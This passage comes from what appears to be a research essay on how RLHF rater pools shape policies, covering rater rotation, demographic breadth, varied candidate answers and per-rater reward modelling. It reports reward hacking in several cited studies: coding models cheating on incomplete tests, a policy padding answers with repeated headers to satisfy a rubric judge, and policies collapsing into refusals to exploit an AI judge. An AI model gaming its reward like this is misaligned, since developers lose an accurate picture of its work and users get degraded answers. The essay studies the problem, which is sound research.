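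If the developer picks the best of 16 outputs, 15% of the chosen answers have the flattering opening, and the quality gain is 1.48, slightly better than with normal distributions. If the developer picks the best of 500, about 99% of the chosen answers have it, and the quality gain falls to 1.07, whereas with normal distributions it would have risen to 2.45. A set of 500 outputs usually includes a few with the flattering opening, so the developer is choosing the best of those few. This is overoptimisation, and it happens even though the variances are the same and quirks play almost no part.

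A feature can also be so rare that raters rarely or never judge it. One that appears in one output in 100,000 would turn up about twice in 100,000 comparisons. Its score then depends mostly on how the reward model generalises from other features, and could be far too high. Strong optimisation can make the feature common in the policy's outputs. Having ten people judge each original pair would only add more opinions about the same two outputs with the feature. To find out what raters think of the feature, the developer has to collect new comparisons on outputs from the trained policy.

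## Does replacing raters during training stop a policy from fitting them?

A developer who collects new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs can use different raters. Whether this removes the first raters' quirks from the policy depends partly on who the new raters are, whether the developer keeps the old comparisons, and whether the next round of training starts from the original model or the latest policy.

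### Three designs

- **Fixed pool.** The same people rate in every round, and the developer assigns each comparison to one of them at random.
- **New pool, old data kept.** Each round has new raters, and the reward model trains on all comparisons so far.
- **New pool, old data dropped.** Each round has new raters, and the reward model trains only on theirs.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) randomly assigned raters to essays that a language model had revised several times. Three of 23 freelancers graded each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay. In training, random assignment would keep one person from providing most of the ratings on a subject, but it would not reduce anyone's share of the data.

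To compare the designs, suppose there are four rounds with ten raters each. The first pool is the one from the earlier example, with one rater who likes summaries. If the developer hires new pools, each of them also has one such person, whose taste is for bullet points in the second pool, rhetorical questions in the third and bold text in the fourth. The original model uses each feature in 20% of its answers, $\tau$ is 0.1, and every round has the same number of pairs that differ only in a given feature. The formula for the trained policy then gives these shares of answers with each feature after round four:

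| Design | Each round starts from the original model | Each round starts from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Summaries 65% | Summaries over 99% |
| New pool, old data kept | All four features 29% | Summaries 94%, bullets 69%, questions 45%, bold 29% |
| New pool, old data dropped | Bold 65%, the others 20% | All four features 65% |

With the old data kept, the reward model fits a mixture of the pools:

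$$\bar p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is how often pool $t$ prefers the answer with the feature, and $w_t$ is that pool's share of the comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the same kind of average over the mental states in which raters work. In the example, the rater who likes summaries ends up supplying a fortieth of the data, just as if the developer had hired forty people at the start. This kind of rotation gives the same averaging benefit described earlier as a bigger pool, but more slowly.

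If the developer drops the old data and restarts training from the original model, the policy loses its habit of writing summaries. But it then fits the newest pool of raters as closely as it fitted the first, and picks up a habit of using bold text instead.

The right-hand column is worse in every row. When each round builds on the latest policy, round two starts with any habit learned in round one, and comparisons from neutral raters don't train it away. When the old data is kept, the first pool's comparisons reward summaries again in every round, which is why the share of summaries reaches 94%.

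These figures assume that the penalty measures drift from the policy at the start of the round. If it measures drift from the original model, the two columns should in theory be the same, because the penalty pulls any unrewarded habit back to 20%. With a weak penalty or a short run, the habit may not return all the way to 20%.

### Getting rid of a habit

New raters can remove a habit that survives the penalty only if at least some of them dislike it. In the example where old data is dropped, the share of summaries would fall from 65% back to 20% if one rater in ten always rejected them.

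She also has to see pairs in which only one answer has a summary. When 65% of answers have one, about 46% of random pairs differ in this way. When 99% do, only 2% differ, so 1,000 comparisons would include about 20 such pairs, and she would judge two of them. Mixing in answers from earlier models would give her more of these pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries from a variety of policies, but did not choose the policies systematically.

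Experiments on other learned behaviours suggest that a policy can unlearn them, though perhaps not completely. *MONA* (2025) started a simulated agent with a policy that always exploited a flaw in its reward, then trained it under incentives that no longer reinforced the exploit. The agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one starting from scratch. The new incentives favoured the intended behaviour, so this resembles hiring raters who prefer answers without summaries.

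Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against incomplete tests that a program could pass by cheating. Switching to complete tests suppressed the cheating, but it came back quickly once the incomplete tests returned. A policy might likewise quickly pick up a habit again, such as ending answers with a summary, if a developer cycles between rater pools and brings back one that favored it. The comparison is loose, because a model has to find a trick to cheat on a test but not to add a summary.

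A habit can also survive in text the policy has already written. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the outputs as training data.

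OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A faulty reward signal caused the habit, not a rater, but a developer who drops a rater pool's comparisons would have the same problem if the policy's old answers stayed in the training data.

### Retraining with the same labeller

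No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of rotating human raters. Such an experiment would train two policies over several rounds with the same prompts, instructions and number of comparisons, but replace the raters for only one of them. It would then measure the habits of both policies and run the rater-disjoint test on both reward models.

The closest evidence on repeated rounds comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller model. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

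They compared three ways of handling the data: keeping all of it, using only the newest round, or sampling from every round to keep the total constant. All three did much better after four rounds than after one. The large model's score for the first-round policy turned negative once that policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, while the scores for the others stayed positive. Keeping all the data worked best. Sampling from every round did only slightly better than using the newest, which suggests that old comparisons helped mainly by increasing the amount of data. Dropping them after four equal rounds discards three quarters of the total.

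The gains shrank with each round and levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained under every design. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image generation, where repeatedly retraining a reward model on the latest generator's images brought only marginal improvement after several rounds.

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. With sampled data, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. Those that continued from the previous policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and final policies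 led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

It is unclear how often real training would go that far. The two final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models, on much shorter texts. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001 compared with 0.05 in Stiennon's main runs. A policy that has drifted less will probably still write answers varied enough for new raters to choose between.

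The main limitation of this study as evidence about rotation is that the simulated labeller never changed and, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the measure of success counts the labeller's quirks as quality. But the fixed labeller makes the study a useful control. Developers who change raters and retrain at the same time may see overoptimisation fall and credit the new raters, even though Wolf and colleagues got a large improvement without changing the labeller.

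Restarting also carries a risk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward functions learned during training failed to train a new policy from scratch. If the developer has dropped the old data, the newest reward model was trained only on the latest policy's outputs and may score a fresh model's outputs badly. The risk may be modest for language models, since Wolf's restarted policies still improved on the first round when they used only the newest data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also avoids training the previous round's models further, to limit overfitting.

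### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the criteria for judging answers instead of the judge. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized". A language model judge marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. When the criteria were not varied, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to fill its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists. The training judge's score on medical questions kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

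Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same subset for all 16 answers to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. With half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% on science and 30.1% on medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% when all the criteria were used. Peak scores hardly changed, so leaving out criteria mostly slowed the decline. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

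The medical results are uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice in only one case, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. The model without dropout scored 23.2%. Their main results use the better run, which gives a gain of 3.0 points, but the other run would give no gain. The science gains are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes, and by more than five points in three of the six comparisons.

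One could apply dropout to people by leaving out a random half of the raters at each step. That would require a separate score for each rater, and it wouldn't remove anyone's quirk. Yang and colleagues show that, before rescaling, dropout on average multiplies the training signal by a constant. It also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They offer this as a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. A rater who likes summaries would still push the policy towards summaries on average, but less steadily. Rotation brings in people with other tastes, which dropout can't do, but it might happen only four times in a project, while dropout happens at each of 600 steps.

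Yang and colleagues' treatment of near-duplicate criteria applies better to raters. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both disappear in only 25% of steps. Dropping them as a block removes both in 50% of steps. Raters who share a group skew are the equivalent of near-duplicate criteria. Replacing half of a pool of American graduates with other American graduates changes the individual quirks but leaves the shared skew. Dropping blocks scored higher than dropping single criteria in all six comparisons the paper reports, although the 2.8-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter medical model is between the later runs of each method. In the earlier runs, dropping single criteria scored 1.1 points higher.

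### What new raters cost

New raters need training before their comparisons are much use. Stiennon and colleagues paid theirs to label a shared set of examples first, sometimes telling them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After that, the raters had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Discussion can raise agreement a lot. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they had talked the comparisons over. A developer who replaces every rater each round has to pay for this training and support each time.

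Untrained raters may judge quite differently from trained ones. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups compared the same 209 pairs of answers and could also call a pair equal. Educated staff who had been through several rounds of training agreed with GPT-4's labels 64% of the time, while people hired from the general public agreed 44% of the time. The groups also differed in education, and agreement with GPT-4 isn't the same as accuracy, but a developer who replaced the first group with the second would be training on noticeably different judgments.

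Rater training also limits what rotation can achieve. Coyne lists the choices a developer makes about raters, including their qualifications, their instructions and how to check their work. If these stay the same, a new pool has passed the same test, read the same guidelines and had the same corrections as the last one. Any preference that came from the guidelines, as InstructGPT's hedging may have, or from working conditions will come back with the new raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that conditions which push most raters' judgments the same way can bias the average even if the raters never influence one another.

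Training raters less strictly would make their judgments more varied, but they would also make more errors and misread the task more often. It may be better to keep training them on matters of fact, such as whether a summary misstates the post, and stop correcting them on style.

### Has the policy changed, or the raters?

Rotation also makes progress harder to measure. Suppose the first pool of raters prefers policy A to a fixed baseline in 60% of comparisons. After another round of training produces policy B, the second pool prefers B to the same baseline in 66%. B may be better, or the second pool may just like this kind of answer more than the first did.

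The developer can find out by having the second pool judge A's old comparisons as well. Call these repeated comparisons anchor items. If $W_2(B)$ is how often the second pool prefers B to the baseline, then

$$W_2(B) - W_1(A) = \underbrace{W_2(B) - W_2(A)}_{\text{policy change}} + \underbrace{W_2(A) - W_1(A)}_{\text{cohort shift}}$$

If the second pool prefers A to the baseline in 65% of comparisons, five of the six points come from the change of raters and one from the change of policy.

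Stiennon and colleagues used anchors of this kind because they worried about "labeler drift", a gradual change in raters' criteria as new people joined and existing ones gained experience. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and reference summaries, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred the model's. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the criteria didn't drift much. But the researchers kept their good raters throughout the project, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer replaced everyone at once.

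Many anchors are needed because individual ratings are unsteady. In the 44 cases where Ghafouri and colleagues found someone scoring identical content inconsistently, the scores differed by about 35 points out of 100 on average. With 200 comparisons per pool, the five-point shift above would have a standard error of 4.8 points, and reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 750 per pool. Using the same items for both pools helps somewhat.

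*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, shows how easily a small set of anchors can fail to detect a change in a rater's standards. Two annotators marked whether examples were annoying, and 80 of the items were hidden repeats. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so the annotator had probably become stricter. But a rise of that size would change only three or four labels in 80. On the repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which could easily be chance. The random order was a better safeguard because it spread the stricter labelling across all kinds of paper.

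A single preference rate on the anchors could stay constant even if the new raters cared more about length and less about accuracy. Some anchors should therefore be pairs of similar quality that differ in one feature, such as whether the response includes a summary, to help detect a change in taste.

An unnoticed shift in raters' standards can also affect training. Overall harshness cancels out in pairwise comparisons, but a change in taste alters what the reward model learns. If the developer discovers that two cohorts followed different standards, some of the old data may be unusable. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports that labelling standards drift as team members are replaced, and that one practitioner lost a lot of data because nobody had a procedure for converting old labels to a new standard.

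### Does ordinary turnover work as rotation?

Raters already come and go because of cost and scheduling, so developers may be getting some rotation without planning it. This turnover is probably much weaker than planned rotation, because the people who leave are not a random sample. Firing the lowest performers, as Stiennon and colleagues did, probably works much like screening for agreement, which does not remove the rater who likes summaries.

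The raters who stay may also supply most of the comparisons. If the 20 or so busiest workers on Anthropic's early assistant had stayed while everyone else was replaced between rounds, the newcomers would have supplied only a fifth of each round's comparisons, no matter what share of the workforce they made up.

Old comparisons usually stay in the training data too. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model on every label they had collected so far, so the 10,790 comparisons behind their first reward model were still in the data for the second. Raters who left after the first round therefore kept influencing the policy. Turnover like this resembles the design that brings in new raters and keeps the old data, except that the raters who stayed still produce most of the new data.

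When a project moves to another vendor, the whole pool of raters may change at once. This is closer to real rotation, but without anchor items that both pools rate, the developer can't tell whether a shift in ratings comes from the new raters' preferences or from a change in the policy. Recording a rater ID and date for every comparison would at least show how much of each round's data came from people who had not rated before.

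## Does a demographically broader pool change what the policy learns?

Rotating raters within one group leaves that group's shared preferences in the data. Recruiting from more groups should dilute those preferences, but the earlier estimate of this effect used illustrative numbers. The actual benefit depends on how strong each group's preferences are and how much of them the model learns in training.

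### One model per group

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 paid participants through the website Prolific, about half living in the United States and half in Germany. Each person scored five responses to gender-related prompts, such as one asking why women are so annoying, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with about three raters for each of 1,761 responses.

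A small model without safety training wrote the responses. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Participants therefore had plenty to disagree about, and their scores differed in about 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher score for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that is the result for sensitivity.) Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly in their ratings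 of any of the five qualities.

The researchers estimated 70 demographic effects and found seven significant ones, where chance alone would produce three or four. The two effects for conservatives have the weakest support of the seven.

Ali and colleagues then trained models in pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the first pair, one model learned from women's toxicity ratings and the other from the same number of men's. In the second, one model learned from liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other from conservatives'. The third pair also used emotional awareness ratings, with one model learning from White participants and the other from Black participants. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the outputs.

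The models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini classified 4.9 percentage points more outputs as emotionally aware when the training ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and 4.6 points more when they came from White rather than Black participants. None of these differences carried over between toxicity and emotional awareness. For example, the models trained on women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

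A demographic skew among raters therefore seems to affect the policy, but only modestly. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the model trained on women's ratings and the one trained on men's. If a mixed pool ends up halfway between the two, moving from an all-male pool to an even mix would change toxicity by less than 0.02. The gap may be smaller on other subjects, since men and women probably disagree more about gender-related prompts than about most things.

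### How firm are the group differences?

The seven models are less independent than they look because they all learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, so a model trained on their ratings had at most 690 of them. A different 138 people might have produced a different result in all seven models. Agreement within groups was also low, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so it matters which individuals took part. A useful control would be to split the raters into random groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, and measure how much the resulting models differ.

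GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be biased. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time. Random errors would blur the differences between models, but if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as White or liberal raters would, it will favour models trained on their ratings. The scores are evidence that the models behave differently, but they don't establish that one group's ratings produce a more emotionally aware model.

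In the emotional awareness results, Black and conservative participants gave higher scores, and the models trained on their ratings did worse. Leniency might explain this. Uniform leniency would cancel out within each pair, but a rater who gives nearly everything a high score distinguishes less between outputs, so a model may learn less from her ratings.

The toxicity results count against this explanation. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings also lowered toxicity, by about 0.146. If liberals' ratings had simply taught the model more of the same thing, the liberal-trained models should have been less toxic than the conservative-trained ones by roughly 0.09, but Ali and colleagues found no significant difference. The groups may therefore have rewarded somewhat different things, though the samples were small enough that this could be chance.

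A direct test of broadening the rater pool would compare a model trained on one group's ratings with a model trained on an equally large mix of ratings from several groups. Ali and colleagues compared single groups with one another, so the benefit of mixing them is still an inference.

### Is disagreement valuable, or just more data?

Ali and colleagues also tried five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. They conclude that disagreement is informative, and that keeping it is about 53% more effective than taking a majority vote. This result may have a simpler explanation, based on the numbers of labels and ratings below, which follow from the size of the dataset.

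| Method | Labels for training | Ratings that determine them | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 5,475 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | Some of the 5,475 | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | 1,761 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | About 260 | At least 520 | −0.039 |

Using one rater per response is similar to keeping every rating, but with a third as much data. It retains minority opinions roughly as often as they occur. It did slightly worse than the majority vote, so keeping every rating loses its advantage when the number of labels is equal.

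The averaging result also undermines the idea that disagreement itself is valuable. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping all three scores, even though reducing them to one number hides the disagreement as thoroughly as a vote does. Unlike an average, a majority vote ignores the outvoted score, and when the three raters chose three different points on the scale, the researchers picked one at random. That may be why the vote barely beat a single rater.

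The result for unanimous responses is probably weak mostly because there are so few of them. If the reduction in toxicity grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, a line through the results for unanimous responses and single raters gives −0.21 for 5,475 labels, close to the actual −0.242. But two points are a weak basis for a trend, and unanimous responses may also be unusually easy. Training on 260 randomly chosen responses would separate the two explanations.

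A larger fall in toxicity doesn't mean a model has learned fewer of its raters' quirks. All seven models started without normal safety behaviour, so almost any sensible ratings would make them less toxic. A model that copied its raters more closely, including their quirks, could score better on this measure.

The remaining experiments suggest that technical choices can matter more than who rates. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, although the yes-or-no set was also smaller because the researchers dropped neutral answers. When the models learned from toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) by only 0.020. In GRPO, a model writes several answers and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. The choice of algorithm made about four times as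 much difference as the choice between women's and men's ratings.

### Raters can only choose from what they see

Ali's participants saw a range of views because the researchers had asked for Republican, patriarchal and egalitarian answers. Developers more often draw several outputs from a model independently, and these may all take the same view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only choose the secular reply she likes best.

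The same limit follows from the formula for a simple reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

Here $f_k(A)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in output $A$, and $w_k$ is the weight learned in training. If neither reply mentions faith, the difference for that feature is zero and its weight drops out of the formula. Votes on this pair then contain no information about that weight, however many religious people cast them.

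This limit applies to quirks too. The rater who likes summaries can't teach the policy to write them if no candidate has one. When candidates are all alike, the policy therefore learns neither the unwanted quirks nor the differences a developer hoped to learn about by recruiting a broader pool.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants from 75 countries who had 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. The dataset includes samples that match the census in the United States and the United Kingdom, and it links each rating to a detailed profile of the participant. The paper uses three case studies to argue that developers should think carefully about which people supply which data.

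PRISM is useful for that purpose, although differences between its groups may partly reflect the topics people chose. Only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English, even though the participants come from 75 countries. The candidate responses come from 21 models, but they may still vary little if the models tend to give similar answers.

### How often do candidates offer an alternative?

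Zhang and colleagues measured this variety along two dimensions of values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity. The researchers gave language models everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and had GPT-4o classify the answers.

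When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help.

If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is traditional, a set of four independent answers contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

If all prompts are alike, coverage of 15% implies that $p$ is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one, and few raters would read 23 answers carefully.

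Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set includes one kind of answer, such as a secular one, the model is less likely to write another of that kind. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although they hadn't specifically asked for either.

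The name describes only part of what happened, because the instruction must also have made the model write traditional answers much more often. If it had only spread the existing traditional answers more evenly across the sets, coverage could have risen from 15% to 22% at most, even if some prompts attract far more traditional answers than others. The increase is fine if the aim is to find out what raters prefer, but the candidates now reflect which values the model treats as diverse, so other differences will still be missing.

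### What training can learn from the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied candidates help by comparing three sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts: independent answers from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers written together by the same Llama model. They replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closest to a given value. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for survival.

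Using one judge with a fixed aim takes human disagreement out of the experiment, so the results depend mainly on the candidates. The researchers trained two Llama models in four ways: by showing them examples in the prompt, by having them imitate the chosen answers, by DPO and by GRPO. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. These are the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO, where 50% would mean no change:

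| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent answers | PRISM's 21 models | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The policy learned each value better from one model's varied answers than from PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models. This was true even of secular-rational values, which the models already tended to express, because the judge's choices between equally secular answers provide little information about any value.

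The 61.6% result for survival values is well above chance, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from independently sampled answers. Their claim that varied answers improved every method for every value also has an exception. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model's win rate for survival values was 42.8% with varied answers and 49.4% with PRISM's. Varied answers did better in every other comparison with PRISM, though by widely differing amounts.

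In the GRPO runs, the researchers often used a weaker drift penalty with varied answers, which lets a policy change more and could explain part of the advantage. The advantage remains where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, with a penalty of 0.1 in both cases, the smaller model's win rate was 82.7% with varied answers and 51.2% with independent answers from the same Llama model.

These experiments support a claim about candidate answers, not about pools of human raters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for varied sampling covers only these two dimensions. With human raters, varied sampling would presumably make both their values and their quirks easier to learn. For example, if only one of the four answers ends with a summary, a rater who likes summaries can show that preference by voting for it.

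### Do people want the missing answers?

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's adults on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. One reply was Llama's default, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a position in between.

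Each choice scored 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional or survival, and each person's scores were then averaged. These averages were spread widely around the middle in every country. When 21 language models answered in English, almost all their answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's averages.

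The survey is stronger evidence that the models' answers are uniform than that people's preferences vary. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. About seven of the 20 prompts concerned each of the two dimensions, so a typical American's score on a dimension depends on fewer than three choices. If people had picked among the three remaining replies at random, their averages would still have spread around the middle of the 0-to-1 scale with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so they contain much less of this noise.

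Some of the spread is probably real, but the survey's averages alone don't show how much. Researchers could check whether people who chose traditional replies on half their prompts also did so on the other half.

Americans chose the default reply 61% of the time and Indians chose it 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Adding other values to the candidate replies may therefore make little difference to what many users choose, particularly in the United States.

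The distributions of human scores looked similar in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, not politics. If they are right, recruiting from more countries would add little on such prompts, and a varied sample from one country would capture most of the differences. Ali's participants in Germany and the United States also gave similar ratings, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same overall tendencies among English and American raters. But most of these comparisons involve Europe and the United States, and they show only that overall tendencies are similar.

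Recruiting raters in more languages, unlike recruiting in more countries, could change the responses they rate. When the models answered in Hindi instead of English, some moved towards traditional and survival values. Any change in the trained policy could therefore come from the responses Hindi-speaking raters see as much as from their preferences.

### A broader dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater chose the best of four replies by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three varied replies together and one default reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together.

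At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how divided people are about the same replies. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. Their instructions were to go by their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, the raters served as evidence of what people prefer, not as an extension of the designers' judgment.

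The work is spread much more evenly than it was for Anthropic's early assistant. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. The busiest rater's share would be roughly 0.3% of the comparisons, whereas Anthropic's main workers averaged about 4% each. If a developer trains one reward model on the whole dataset, any individual's quirk should have little influence.

Skew toward some demographic groups is harder to avoid. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers recruited a second wave of raters from underrepresented groups, then selected 2,215 people so that the mix of age, gender and ethnicity was close to their targets. They couldn't balance education. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, and between 74% and 82% of raters in each country had a post-secondary degree.

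A high level of education was also the trait that raters shared across all four surveys from 2020 to 2022. If graduates in Brazil, India and France like the same kind of prose, recruiting from all three countries won't dilute that preference. The candidate replies also limit the dataset, because one model wrote all of them. Four replies can express different values but share a tone or layout, and raters then have no way to object to it.

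### Pleasing raters and exploiting them

These three studies measure whether a model becomes less toxic, more emotionally aware or closer to a chosen value. None of them compares how much overoptimisation occurs with broad and narrow pools of human raters.

Zhang and colleagues found that models exploited the rater during GRPO training. When the drift penalty was too weak, models that were supposed to learn traditional or survival values from independently sampled answers tended to collapse into refusals. Some of those trained with PRISM's answers replied "no" to almost every statement. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the penalty, but did not measure the exploitation. The exploited rater was also an AI judge, so the result does not show whether a broader human pool would have been harder to exploit.

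Community Alignment could support a proper test. Some of its Indian raters worked in English, so researchers could train one reward model on American raters and another on an equal mixture of Americans and English-speaking Indians, keeping the number of people, the number of comparisons and the kinds of prompts the same. They could then optimise a policy against each reward model and have new raters from both countries judge the outputs at regular intervals. If the new raters' approval peaks later with the mixed pool, broadening the pool delays exploitation. If approval of both policies starts to decline at the same point, the reward models are probably rewarding something that both groups like, or an error that neither group caused.

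Until someone runs an experiment like this, the case for broadening the rater pool to prevent exploitation depends mostly on the arithmetic of averaging. The experiments do support the claims that changing which group does the rating can shift the rated behaviour by a few points, and that a policy learns more from any preference when the candidate responses differ on it.

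## Does modelling each rater prevent the fit or move it?

An ordinary reward model learns one score for everybody, even when the raters are rotated or more varied. Modelling each rater separately can help most when raters want incompatible things.

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer a list to prose, and 40% strongly dislike lists. If every rater always votes for their preference, lists win 60% of the comparisons between equally good answers. The pooled reward model gives lists a score advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and training with $\tau$ at 0.1 raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 94%. The votes don't show how strongly the minority dislikes lists. If a list gives each majority rater one point and takes three from each minority rater, raters lose an average of 0.6 points per list.

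But people who care less tend to vote less consistently, which can reverse the result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who prefers lists by one point chooses them 73% of the time, and a rater who prefers prose by three points chooses it 95% of the time. Lists then win only 46% of comparisons, and their share of the policy's answers falls to 4%. The same preferences can produce a policy that nearly always writes lists or one that hardly ever does, depending on how consistently people vote.

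### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. They prove that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does on average against all the options:

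$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

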